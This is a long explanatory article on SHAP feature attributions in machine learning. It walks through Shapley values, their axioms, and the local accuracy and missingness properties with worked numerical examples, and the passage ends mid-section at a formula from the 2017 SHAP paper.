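# SHAP values and the three properties behind them: local accuracy, missingness and consistency

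## How SHAP splits a prediction among features

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a machine-learning model's predictions one at a time. For a given input, such as a patient's record or a loan application, it assigns each feature (age, blood pressure, income) a number that is positive if the feature raised the prediction and negative if it lowered it. The numbers add up to the difference between this prediction and the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee introduced the method in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). They took its central formula from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley had proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants. They argued for using it on the grounds that no other attribution method can satisfy all three properties of local accuracy, missingness and consistency.

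Some models hardly need such a method. In *Explaining prediction models and individual predictions with feature contributions*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2014) start with the linear model $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$. Both features are spread evenly between −1 and 1, so each averages 0 and the output averages 4. For the input (1/2, 1/3), the first feature's contribution is its coefficient times its distance from its average, which is 1. The second feature's contribution, calculated the same way, is −1. The two contributions cancel, so the prediction equals the average output of 4.

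This recipe fails once features interact. Suppose a model outputs 1 if at least one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise, with each feature equally likely to be 0 or 1. For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Replacing either feature alone with a random value leaves the output at 1, because the other feature is enough. Varying one feature at a time therefore gives both features zero credit, even though the output is 1/4 higher than the 3/4 expected when both are unknown. Štrumbelj and Kononenko concluded that an explanation has to look at every subset of the features, and SHAP does the same.

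### Coalitions and marginal contributions

Let $f$ be the model, $x$ the input to explain, and $N$ the set of its $M$ features. A coalition is a subset $S$ of $N$ whose features are treated as known, while the rest are treated as absent. A value function $v$ assigns each coalition a model output $v(S)$, written $f_x(S)$ in the SHAP papers. In SHAP, $v(S)$ is the model's expected output when the known features are held at their values in $x$ and the absent ones vary. The absent features can be varied in more than one way. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, regard this choice as often the most consequential in Shapley-based attribution, though the main candidates coincide when the features are independent.

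The value $v(N)$ is the prediction $f(x)$, made with every feature known. The base value $v(\varnothing)$ is the expected output when no features are known. The marginal contribution of feature $i$ to a coalition $S$ is the change $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ when $i$ joins $S$.

*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) illustrates this with a small model, Model A, which scores patients on two symptoms, fever and cough. It outputs 80 if both are present and 0 otherwise. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. The patient whose prediction we want to explain has both symptoms.

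| Known features | Outputs to average | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|---|
| none | 80, 0, 0, 0 | 20 |
| fever | 80, 0 | 40 |
| cough | 80, 0 | 40 |
| fever and cough | 80 | 80 |

The base value is 20 and the prediction is 80, which leaves 60 points to divide between fever and cough. The amount fever adds depends on the order in which the symptoms are considered. Fever adds 20 if it comes first (from 20 to 40) and 40 if cough is already known (from 40 to 80). Cough follows the same pattern, so whichever symptom comes second adds more. There is no reason to prefer either order, so SHAP averages each symptom's contribution over both.

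| Order | Fever adds | Cough adds |
|---|---|---|
| fever, then cough | 20 | 40 |
| cough, then fever | 40 | 20 |
| average | 30 | 30 |

Each symptom gets 30, and 20 + 30 + 30 = 80.

To check this answer against intuition, Lundberg and colleagues showed Model A to 34 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. They described it as a disease risk that had risen from 20 to 80 and asked people to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. Most often, people split the points evenly. A smaller group favoured fever, which was at the top of the decision tree in the diagram, and fewer still favoured cough. This result supports the method only modestly, because Model A treats the two symptoms exactly alike. Anyone who thinks that symptoms with the same effect deserve the same credit will choose 30 and 30, without needing an opinion about averaging over orders.

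### The Shapley value

The average over orders is the Shapley value. With $M$ features there are $M!$ orders in which to add them. Write $\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)$ for the features that come before $i$ in the order $O$. Then the attribution to feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!} \sum_{O} \left[ v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O) \cup \{i\}) - v(\mathrm{Pre}_i(O)) \right].$$

In *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, Datta, Sen and Zick describe the Shapley value by imagining players who enter a room one at a time in random order. Each player receives the amount her arrival adds to the value of the group already inside, and her Shapley value is the expected amount she receives.

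Most of the SHAP literature uses a second form, which sums over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \,\not\ni\, i} w(s)\,\bigl( v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \bigr), \qquad w(s) = \frac{s!\,(M-1-s)!}{M!}.$$

The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and $s = |S|$ is the number of features in it.

The two agree because a feature's marginal contribution depends only on which features came before it, not on their order. For a coalition $S$ without $i$, the members of $S$ can be arranged before $i$ in $|S|!$ ways and the remaining features after it in $(M-|S|-1)!$ ways, so $|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!$ orders put exactly $S$ ahead of $i$. Dividing by $M!$, the total number of orders, gives the probability that a random order does so, which is the weight in the formula.

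With two features both weights are 1/2, but with three players the weights differ, as an example from Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper shows. Three men answer quiz questions and together earn as many dollars as the best of them has correct answers. The first man got five right, the second four and the third none, so they earn 5 dollars. In the coalition form, the first man's contributions to the empty group (5) and to the other two men together (1) each have weight 1/3. His contributions to the second man alone (1) and to the third man alone (5) each have weight 1/6. The total is 3 dollars. Across the six possible orders, he adds 5, 5, 1, 5, 1 and 1, which also averages to 3. The second man gets 2 dollars, since he adds 4 whenever he arrives before the first man and nothing otherwise. The third gets nothing. Lundberg and Lee gave this story to 52 people, whose answers agreed much better with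 Shapley values than with those of the rival method DeepLIFT. This result is better evidence than the even split of Model A because the shares are unequal, though it still concerns a single small game.

Datta and colleagues interpret the weights as the probabilities of drawing each coalition by picking a size from 0 to $M-1$ at random, then picking a coalition of that size at random. The fraction in the coalition form equals $\frac{1}{M}$ times $1/\binom{M-1}{|S|}$, so each size has the same total weight, split equally among the coalitions of that size. With ten features, the empty coalition and the coalition of all nine others each have a weight of 1/10 in a feature's attribution. A coalition of four has a weight of only 1/1260, because there are 126 coalitions of that size. A feature's SHAP value therefore depends heavily on its effect when no other feature is known and its effect when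 all the others are known.

Computing the formula exactly takes much more work as the number of features grows. Ten features form 1,024 coalitions and thirty form over a billion, so practical algorithms have to sample coalitions or exploit the model's structure.

### Shapley's axioms

Averaging over orders sounds reasonable, but so might other rules. Shapley's achievement was to show that a short list of demands on a fair division leaves no alternative to this one. In the form now usual, the axioms are these:

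- Efficiency: the shares of all players add up to $v(N)$, the worth of the whole group.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them get equal shares.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- Additivity: if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share in it is the sum of that player's shares in the two.

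Shapley (1953) used three axioms in *A value for n-person games*. According to Sobolev's *Shapley value*, the original efficiency axiom applied to any group that contains every player who makes a difference. Narahari (2012) points out in the lecture notes *The Shapley Value* that this single axiom implies both efficiency and the null-player rule. Game theorists also assume that the empty coalition is worth nothing, whereas a model has a base value, $v(\varnothing)$, which need not be zero. Subtracting the base value from every $v(S)$ sets the empty coalition's value to zero and leaves all marginal contributions unchanged. For a prediction, efficiency therefore means that the attributions add up to $f(x) - v(\varnothing)$.

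Model A is small enough to show why the axioms allow only one answer. In a simple game, a coalition earns a fixed amount if it includes every member of some group $D$, and nothing otherwise. Players outside $D$ are null players, so they get nothing. Those inside are interchangeable, so by symmetry and efficiency they split the amount evenly. Every game is a sum of such simple games in exactly one way, so additivity determines each player's share. With its base value subtracted, Model A breaks down into 20 points for fever alone, 20 for cough alone and 20 that appear only when both are known. Each symptom keeps its own 20 and gets half of the joint 20, for a total of 30, as before.

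In *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) defined an interaction for every subset of features, divided it equally among the subset's members, and proved that the resulting attributions were Shapley values. In the earlier "at least one" model, each feature alone accounts for 1/4. The two are redundant, so their interaction is −1/4. Splitting it equally takes 1/8 from each feature, leaving each with 1/8.

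Additivity is the axiom that people dispute. Datta and colleagues thought it made little intuitive sense for measuring influence. They preferred Peyton Young's 1985 characterisation of the Shapley value, which replaces additivity and the null-player rule with a condition on how shares respond when a player's contributions grow. Their objection is weaker when the model is itself a sum. A boosted ensemble adds up the outputs of many decision trees, so additivity means only that one can explain each tree separately and add the results. Lundberg and colleagues use that fact in their algorithm for trees.

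### Explanations as additive models

Lundberg and Lee's own contribution in 2017 began with a change of viewpoint. They proposed to treat an explanation as a model in its own right, a simple function $g$ that stands in for $f$ around one input. The explanations they had in mind all have the form

$$g(z') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i z'_i,$$

where each $z'_i$ is 1 or 0. They call any method that produces such a $g$ an additive feature attribution method. The number $\phi_i$ is what feature $i$ adds when its switch is on, and $\phi_0$ is what remains when all switches are off.

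The switches are simplified inputs, written as vectors of ones and zeros. A mapping $h_x$, specific to the input $x$, converts them into ordinary inputs that the model can process, with $h_x(x') = x$ for the simplified version $x'$ of the input itself. For a text, a 1 can mean that a word keeps its original count and a 0 that its count drops to zero. For an image, each switch can control a patch of pixels, and a 0 replaces the patch with an average of its surroundings. SHAP's own mapping treats a switched-off feature as missing. Since most models cannot run with missing values, SHAP uses the expected output given the remaining features, which is the value function $v(S)$, where $S$ is the set of features switched on.

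For Model A the explanation is $g(z') = 20 + 30z'_1 + 30z'_2$, where the first switch is fever and the second is cough. It matches $v$ when both are on (80) and when both are off (20), but not when only one is on, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce an interaction. With only fever on, for example, $g$ gives 50 while $v$ is 40. Without fever, the model's output for this patient would fall from 80 to 0, so the 30 points for fever should not be read as a forecast of that change.

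Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods produce explanations of this form. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one input. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation work backwards through a neural network, and the other three methods use Shapley values directly.

| Method | What a 0 stands for | Source of the attributions |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | a word count of zero, or a patch of averaged pixels | linear regression on the model's outputs for altered inputs, with more weight on those close to $x$ |
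| DeepLIFT | a reference value that the user picks as typical | rules that trace the change in output back to the inputs |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | the value zero | equivalent to DeepLIFT with every reference activation at zero |
| Shapley regression values | a model trained without the feature | Shapley formula over models retrained on every subset |
| Shapley sampling values | an average over training samples | Shapley formula, estimated from a sample |
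| Quantitative Input Influence | random draws of the feature | a nearly identical sampling estimate |

DeepLIFT, for example, fits the additive form because its attributions add up by construction to the difference between the output for $x$ and the output for the reference input. The reference output is $\phi_0$, and the attributions are the other terms.

Methods that share the additive form have less in common than the word "unified" suggests, because the form doesn't determine the numbers. For Model A, 20 + 50 + 10 is as additive as 20 + 30 + 30. The numbers also depend on what a 0 means, which is shown in the middle column of the table. Two methods that both applied Shapley's formula would still give different results if a 0 meant a typical value in one and retraining without the feature in the other. Lundberg and Lee therefore state their uniqueness result for a given mapping $h_x$.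 The common form gave them a single class of methods to prove a theorem about.

### From regression to SHAP

Statisticians had already been dividing credit this way. Lipovetsky and Conklin (2001), in *Analysis of regression in game theory approach*, used the Shapley value to compare the importance of predictors in a regression when the predictors are correlated and ordinary coefficients can mislead. According to Pintér's *Regression games*, Chevan and Sutherland had divided a regression's fit in the same way in 1991, without recognising that they were using the Shapley value. Both pairs divided $R^2$, the share of variance that the whole regression explains. Lundberg and Lee instead describe Shapley regression values in terms of the prediction for one input.

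Štrumbelj and Kononenko extended this approach to single predictions. In 2009, they first did this by retraining the classifier on every subset of features. Their 2010 paper avoided retraining by averaging the existing model's output over possible values of the absent features, and it added a sampling method to keep the computation manageable. By 2014, they were defining the worth of a subset as the model's expected output given the values of the features in it, for regression as well as classification. SHAP adopted this value function three years later.

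Datta and colleagues adopted the Shapley value in 2016 because they were concerned with accountability. They asked, for instance, whether a hiring system uses an applicant's gender or only the ability to lift heavy weights. Their framework can also divide up other quantities among features, such as the difference in approval rates between two groups. They form coalitions from the features whose values they randomise, whereas SHAP forms them from the features whose values are known. Both give the same Shapley value, because reversing every ordering of the features turns one calculation into the other.

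In the same year, Lundberg and Lee (2016) proposed "expectation Shapley values" in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, a short precursor to the SHAP paper, and connected these values with LIME, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation. They justified the values by efficiency, symmetry and monotonicity, the conditions in Young's theorem. In the 2017 paper, efficiency became local accuracy and monotonicity became consistency. Lundberg and Lee dropped symmetry, which they now considered redundant, and added missingness to fit the game-theoretic proof to simplified inputs.

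Local accuracy requires the base value plus all the attributions to equal the prediction. Missingness requires an attribution of zero for any feature marked as absent from the input. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature's marginal contributions all rise or stay the same, the feature's attribution does not fall.

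## Local accuracy: the attributions add up to the prediction

Local accuracy is the bookkeeping rule among the three properties. Lundberg and Lee state it as a condition on the explanation $g$, which has to agree with the model at the input $x$:

$$f(x) = g(x') = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i x'_i .$$

When every feature is present, each $x'_i$ is 1, so the constant plus all the attributions must equal the prediction. This 2017 wording leaves the constant free. An explanation that set $\phi_0 = f(x)$ and gave every feature zero would pass. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, closed the gap by requiring $\phi_0$ to be the base value, so that the property becomes

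$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \phi_i = f(x) - v(\varnothing).$$

SHAP values satisfy local accuracy because the features' marginal contributions, taken in any one order, are successive steps from $v(\varnothing)$ to $v(N)$, such as 20 to 40 to 80 in Model A. The contributions sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$ in every order, so their averages over all orders, the SHAP values, do too.

Local accuracy is the efficiency axiom from game theory, which researchers who work on gradient methods for neural networks call completeness. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the best-known of these methods, Integrated Gradients, in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The user picks a baseline input $r$, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from $r$ to $x$ and adds up each feature's effect on the output along the way. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the attributions then sum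 to $f(x) - f(r)$. Sundararajan and his co-authors treat completeness as a sanity check on the attributions. They think it matters most when people use the score as a number, as in setting an insurance premium, and not just to pick the top label. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds that completeness lets us interpret the size and sign of an attribution as an amount of model output, measured from the baseline.

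### The linear model

In a linear model one can see exactly where the base value comes from. Let $f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$, and let $\mu_j$ be the mean of feature $j$ in the background data, the sample of inputs that SHAP uses to fill in absent features. If the absent features vary independently of the known ones, then

$$v(S) = b + \sum_{j \in S} w_j x_j + \sum_{j \notin S} w_j \mu_j .$$

When feature $j$ joins a coalition, its term changes from $w_j \mu_j$ to $w_j x_j$ and nothing else moves. The marginal contribution is the same for every coalition, so averaging has no effect:

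$$\phi_j = w_j (x_j - \mu_j), \qquad \phi_0 = v(\varnothing) = b + \sum_j w_j \mu_j .$$

Lundberg and Lee call this result Linear SHAP, but their 2017 corollary mistakenly gives $\phi_0 = b$. With $b$ as the constant, the total differs from the prediction by $\sum_j w_j \mu_j$, so the corollary holds only when that sum is zero. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, can use the intercept as the base value because they first shift their features to have mean zero. The 2019 definition of $\phi_0$ gives the right constant in every case.

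The problem did not show up in the earlier example, $f(x_1, x_2) = 2x_1 - 3x_2 + 4$, because both features averaged 0. Suppose instead that each feature is spread evenly between 0 and 1 in the background data, so that each averages 1/2. The input is still (1/2, 1/3) and the prediction is still 4.

| Feature means in the background | Base value | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
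| 0 and 0 | 4 | 1 | −1 | 4 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | 3.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 |

With the intercept of 4 in place of 3.5, the second row would add up to 4.5.

### The base value depends on the background data

Both rows of the table use the same model and input, but every number except the total differs. SHAP values divide up the gap between a prediction and the average prediction over a background dataset, so changing the background dataset can change the attributions. The first feature's attribution is 1 when its value is unusually high compared with the background and 0 when its value is typical.

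With images, one can sometimes ignore the reference point, because the attributions nearly add up to the prediction itself if the network's output for a black image is close to zero. Tabular data, however, rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can change the attributions fundamentally, according to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026). *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017), which presents DeepLIFT, advises users to ask "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

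In lending, the choice of comparison group can change the reason a bank gives for refusing credit. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and used Shapley values to compare each declined applicant with applicants who narrowly passed. One declined applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available revolving credit. The researchers compared her first with a random sample of near-passing applicants, then with the near-passing applicants whom the model's trees treated as most similar to her. The table gives her attributions in log-odds of default.

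| Comparison group | Delinquency | Revolving credit | Total gap, all features |
|---|---|---|---|
| random near-passing applicants | 1.87 | −0.07 | 1.76 |
| most similar near-passing applicants | 0.61 | 1.14 | 1.75 |

On average, the random group used as much of its credit as she did, but only about half of its members had ever been delinquent. Everyone in the similar group had a delinquency, and their average credit use was 27%. So she differed from the random group mainly in her delinquency and from the similar group in her heavy borrowing. Sudjianto and Burakov picked this case because the shift was unusually large, but the leading reason changed for 32% of declined applicants. Both sets of attributions add up exactly. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that this shows only that the attributions account for the chosen comparison, not that the comparison was appropriate.

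Analysts can also change the background without meaning to. SHAP software often uses a random sample of about 100 rows as the background to save time. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained the same loan refusal twice with the same model. One run ranked credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest, while the other ranked savings, checking account status and credit history highest. Some of this variation may come from the random sampling of coalitions. Hwang and colleagues treat runs on different random samples as approximations to one target, the Shapley values for the full training data. If the software instead summarises the background by clustering, the target changes, and the attributions can differ sharply from those for the full data.

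### Log-odds or probability

The attributions add up to the prediction only on the scale SHAP was run on. Many classifiers first compute a score in log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and then convert it to a probability $p$ with an S-shaped curve. If the reference input has log-odds of 0 and two features each add 2, the attributions add up to the predicted log-odds of 4, not to the corresponding probability of about 0.98.

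| Known features | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| either one | 2 | 0.88 |
| both | 4 | 0.98 |

In log-odds, each feature gets an attribution of 2. In probability, whichever feature comes first adds 0.38 and the other adds 0.10, so each gets 0.24. Both explanations are locally accurate on their own scale, but no fixed factor converts attributions from one scale to the other. Converting each 2 to a probability and adding the results would give 1.76.

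Converting the base value from log-odds to a probability doesn't give the average probability either. Sudjianto and Burakov consider a case where log-odds of 0 and 4 are equally likely. The average log-odds is 2, but the average probability is 0.74, which corresponds to log-odds of 1.05.

Attributions can even differ in sign between the log-odds and probability scales. Kumar and Chandran studied logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. For an input with both features exactly at their means, the log-odds attributions are zero, but the probability attributions are both positive whenever the intercept is positive. With an intercept of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, their formulas give the two features about 7 and 2 percentage points. The probability curve flattens out towards 1, so a fall in the log-odds lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases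 it. Uncertainty about a feature therefore lowers the expected probability, and learning that the feature is average raises it. The most important feature can also differ between the scales.

The right scale depends on the purpose. A bank that wants to explain an expected default rate needs probabilities. Log-odds are better for seeing how much evidence each feature supplied when the model is nearly certain. In an example from *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), two redundant cues support the same answer. Removing one lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943, so attributions in probability make both cues look minor. The SHAP library has an option to explain log-odds instead, but it cannot convert attributions exactly from one scale to the other afterwards. Lundberg and colleagues note that there is no simple way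 to adjust Shapley values for a non-linear transformation of the output.

### Products of models

The SHAP values of the average of two models are the averages of the models' SHAP values, but the SHAP values of a product are harder to work out. Car insurers often multiply a prediction of how many claims a customer will make by a prediction of the cost per claim. Matthews and Hartman (2021), in *mSHAP*, devised a way to combine the SHAP values of the two parts.

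Suppose, for illustration, that a customer's predicted claim frequency is 0.3, made up of a base value of 0.1, plus 0.1 for age and 0.1 for mileage. The predicted cost per claim is \$2,000, made up of a base value of \$1,000, plus \$1,000 for age and nothing for mileage. The expected cost is \$600. Multiplying out the two sums gives these terms:

- \$100 from multiplying the two base values
- \$300 that involves only age and the base values
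- \$100 that involves only mileage and a base value
- \$100 from multiplying mileage's effect on frequency by age's effect on cost

mSHAP splits the mixed term equally, which gives age \$350 and mileage \$150. One correction remains. The average of a product is generally not the product of the averages, so the base value of the combined model might be \$150, not \$100. The attributions must then shrink by \$50 in total. mSHAP spreads this correction in proportion to their absolute sizes, which leaves \$315 for age and \$135 for mileage. Together with the base value of \$150, they add up to \$600.

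Matthews and Hartman prove that mSHAP's attributions always add up to the prediction, but they do not claim that the attributions are exact SHAP values. In 2,520 simulated settings, mSHAP's values had the same sign as estimates from Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose algorithm, 84.8% of the time and gave features the same rank 62.5% of the time. Because Kernel SHAP's values are also estimates, some of the disagreement may not be mSHAP's error. mSHAP's advantage is speed. Matthews and Hartman put the computing time for five million policies with 45 variables at under three hours, compared with about 131 days for Kernel SHAP.

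They also tried three other ways of spreading the correction. All of them preserve local accuracy, but agreement on the sign fell as low as 71.4%.

### How little the sum determines

Local accuracy alone does not determine the attributions when there is more than one feature, because it gives only one equation for $M$ unknowns, one per feature. For Model A, any two attributions that add up to 60 satisfy it, such as 60 for fever and 0 for cough, or 100 for fever and −40 for cough.

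Several methods satisfy local accuracy but give different attributions. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT satisfy it by construction, the latter under the name summation-to-delta. So does the Saabas method for decision trees, which follows a single order of features down the tree. Consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated Gradients credits all of it to $x_1$, which is the smaller input along the whole path from the baseline and so determines the output. The Shapley value gives each input 1/2, because raising either one alone leaves the output at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer. DeepLIFT's original rule also gave everything to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues thought this obscured the fact that both inputs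 matter, and added a new rule to fix it.

LIME need not satisfy local accuracy, because a regression that minimises its total error can miss any single point, including $x$ itself. For Model A, an equally weighted least-squares fit to the four values 20, 40, 40 and 80 gives the additive model $15 + 30z'_1 + 30z'_2$. This model gives each symptom the same 30 points as SHAP but predicts 75 instead of 80 for the patient with both symptoms. LIME gives extra weight to inputs close to $x$, which reduces this error but may not eliminate it. Kernel SHAP also uses regression but constrains the attributions to add up to the prediction.

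### Accuracy at a point is not accuracy nearby

Local accuracy fixes only the sum of the attributions at $x$. Despite its name, it doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model behaves around $x$. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one variable that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays flat after that. With a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the output has risen by 1, so local accuracy forces an attribution of 1. But small changes to $x$ around 2 have no effect on the output, so it would be a mistake to read the attribution as a sensitivity.

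LIME, by contrast, is designed to show how the model behaves in a neighbourhood of the input. *s-LIME* (2022) therefore describes SHAP and LIME as complementary rather than competing. *REVEL Framework to measure Local Linear Explanations for black-box models* (2022) scores how well an explanation agrees with the model at the input separately from how well it agrees around the input. In its tests on image classifiers, SHAP matched several versions of LIME at the input but did worse than one of them on the surrounding inputs.

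An explanation can also add up exactly to the prediction for the full input but fit poorly when some features are removed. In the 2026 study of redundant cues, the SHAP attributions summed to the model's log-odds for each full input, but on a language task the same additive explanations had a median weighted $R^2$ of only 0.333 across inputs with some features removed.

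## Missingness: one name for two different requirements

The equation for local accuracy multiplies each attribution $\phi_i$ by its switch $x'_i$. An absent feature therefore drops out of the sum, and its attribution could be 7 or −1,000 without affecting the total. Missingness, as Lundberg and Lee defined it in 2017, removes this freedom by setting the attribution to zero:

$$x'_i = 0 \implies \phi_i = 0.$$

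A model might score film reviews by counting words, with one switch for each word in its vocabulary. If a review doesn't contain the word "dull", the switch for "dull" is 0 and missingness requires its attribution to be zero. In a table of patients or loan applicants, each row usually has a value in every column, so all the switches are 1 and the condition $x'_i = 0$ never holds. Any attributions then satisfy missingness, including 100 for fever and −40 for cough in Model A.

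Analysts have some choice in what counts as absent. In the mapping that LIME uses for text, a word that doesn't occur is absent. An analyst could instead treat a count of zero as an ordinary value, with the switch at 1. Suppose "dull" has a coefficient of −2 in a linear model and appears 0.1 times in the average review. For a review without the word, the formula for linear models then attributes −2 × (0 − 0.1) = 0.2 points to "dull". LIME's convention explains the score using only the words in the review, while the alternative also counts words that a typical review might have contained.

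Lundberg and Lee needed the rule because a cooperative game has a fixed set of players who all share in the proceeds, whereas a simplified input can have some features marked absent. Missingness excludes those features from the division so that Shapley's and Young's theorems apply to the rest. It did not help Lundberg and Lee choose between methods, since all six they unified already satisfied it. *The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on their theorem, considers only inputs with every feature observed. It can therefore drop missingness without loss and restate the theorem with just local accuracy and consistency.

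### Null effects under the same name

In their 2019 paper on tree models, Lundberg and colleagues kept the name but changed the condition. Missingness now meant that

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S \implies \phi_i = 0.$$

This is Shapley's null-player axiom. Lundberg and colleagues describe it as similar to "null effects" in game theory, which is a clearer name. The switch $x'_i$ no longer appears, so the condition can apply to an input with every feature present.

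Null effects requires more than the 2017 rule. For example, Model A could take the patient's locker number as a third feature, which it ignores and which is unrelated to the symptoms. Giving fever, cough and locker number 20 points each would then satisfy the 2017 rule but violate null effects. SHAP gives them 30, 30 and 0 points.

The 2017 rule can still require a zero attribution where the null effects condition does not, when a feature is absent from the input but would change the output if switched on. In the film-review model the two conditions agree. LIME's mapping gives "dull" a count of zero whether its switch is on or off, so the word adds nothing to any coalition and is a null player as well as an absent feature.

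Lundberg and colleagues call missingness a "trivial property" that all previous explanation methods satisfy. That is a fair description of the 2017 rule but a doubtful one of null effects. LIME, for instance, can violate it when the sample of altered inputs is unrepresentative. Suppose the sample for the enlarged Model A has only four inputs:

| Features switched on | $v(S)$ |
|---|---|
| none | 20 |
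| fever | 40 |
| cough | 40 |
| fever, cough and locker number | 80 |

An additive model fits these four values exactly with a constant of 20 and 20 points for each feature. The locker number is credited with the 20 points that belong to fever and cough jointly, because in this sample it is on only when both symptoms are. Such a large error is unlikely in practice because LIME normally draws far more than four samples, but the additive form does not rule it out.

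Neither version of missingness makes SHAP the only possible answer, because neither includes symmetry. But the null effects version excludes some strange explanations that the 2017 version allows, so readers need to know which version a paper uses.

### Usage in later papers

A paper that uses the name "missingness" may mean either requirement. Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022), in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*, define missingness as null effects and refer readers to the 2017 paper for the proofs, although that paper states the other condition. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) also uses "missingness" for the null-player axiom and lists it with efficiency, symmetry and linearity.

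Others keep to the 2017 meaning. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) applies missingness to a feature "already marked as missing in the input being explained". In *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, Pollard and Wray (2025) separate the two ideas, listing the null-player rule as a property of the Shapley value and missingness as a property of additive explanations. They study models that answer questions about videos, using the video's frames and the words of the question and answers as features. They switch a feature off by blacking out the frame or replacing the word with a blank space. Every frame and word they explain is present in the original input, so of the two requirements, only the null-player rule constrains their attributions.

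Sarpong and Commey give a third version, in which a feature gets zero attribution if $x_i = x'_i$. Here $x'$ is apparently a baseline input rather than a binary vector marking which features are present. Shapley values satisfy this version if absent features take their values from that one baseline, because replacing a value with an identical one changes nothing. They can violate it if absent features vary over a whole dataset and the baseline is the dataset's mean. In Kumar and Chandran's logistic regression, for example, both features were equal to their means but still got positive attributions on the probability scale.

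*LLpowershap*, a paper on feature selection, uses "missingness" in yet another sense, for the absence that an algorithm simulates when it leaves a feature out of a coalition.

### Blank entries in the data

"Missing" suggests an empty spreadsheet cell to anyone who works with data, and some statements of the property encourage that reading. *Causal SHAP* (2025) refers to an instance "missing a feature-value". *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (Van Batenburg, 2025) gives the example of a failed measurement.

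Many models can use the fact that a cell is blank, so a blank cell is not necessarily an absent feature. Lundberg and colleagues used records of 147,000 hospital procedures to predict how long procedures would take. They filled the blanks with column averages for their linear model and neural network, but left them in for their boosted trees. Such trees learn in training which branch a blank should follow, so "blank" works like any other value.

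Suppose a tree predicts 90 minutes when a blood test is blank and 120 minutes when it is recorded, perhaps because doctors skip the test before simple operations. If half of all patients have had the test, the base value is 105. For a patient without the test, the prediction is 90, so the blank entry has an attribution of −15. If we treated the blank as an absent feature and set its attribution to zero, the explanation would add up to 105 instead of 90 and violate local accuracy.

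*DynSHAP* (2026) treats unrecorded measurements as absent. It explains models that predict a patient's survival curve from measurements taken over time, and assigns a contribution to each pair of a feature and a time period. If nobody recorded the feature for that patient in that period, the pair gets zero. This use of the 2017 rule is legitimate as long as the model ignores the gap. If the model has learned that patients with few recorded tests tend to be healthier, the rule hides the gap's effect on the prediction.

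When analysts fill in a blank beforehand, the cell's switch is 1, so the 2017 rule does not apply and the attribution depends on the value they chose. In a linear model with a coefficient of 2 and a feature mean of 10, filling the blank with the mean gives an attribution of 0, while filling it with 13, estimated from similar patients, gives 6. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares the SHAP values that result from different imputation methods.

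### Features the model never uses

Null effects is a condition on the value function, not on the model's formula. In the quiz example, the formula for the group's earnings uses all three men's scores, but the third man is a null player because he got no answers right. Conversely, a feature that the formula never uses can get credit under the conditional value function if it is correlated with one that the formula does use.

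### Errors in the 2017 statement

If missingness is there to handle inputs with absent parts, the theorem ought to work for such inputs. Van Batenburg, in a bachelor's thesis in mathematics at the University of Amsterdam, showed that the published version does not. Let $P$ be the set of features present in the input, so that the prediction is $v(P)$. The formula in the 2017 paper amounts to

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\bigr].$$

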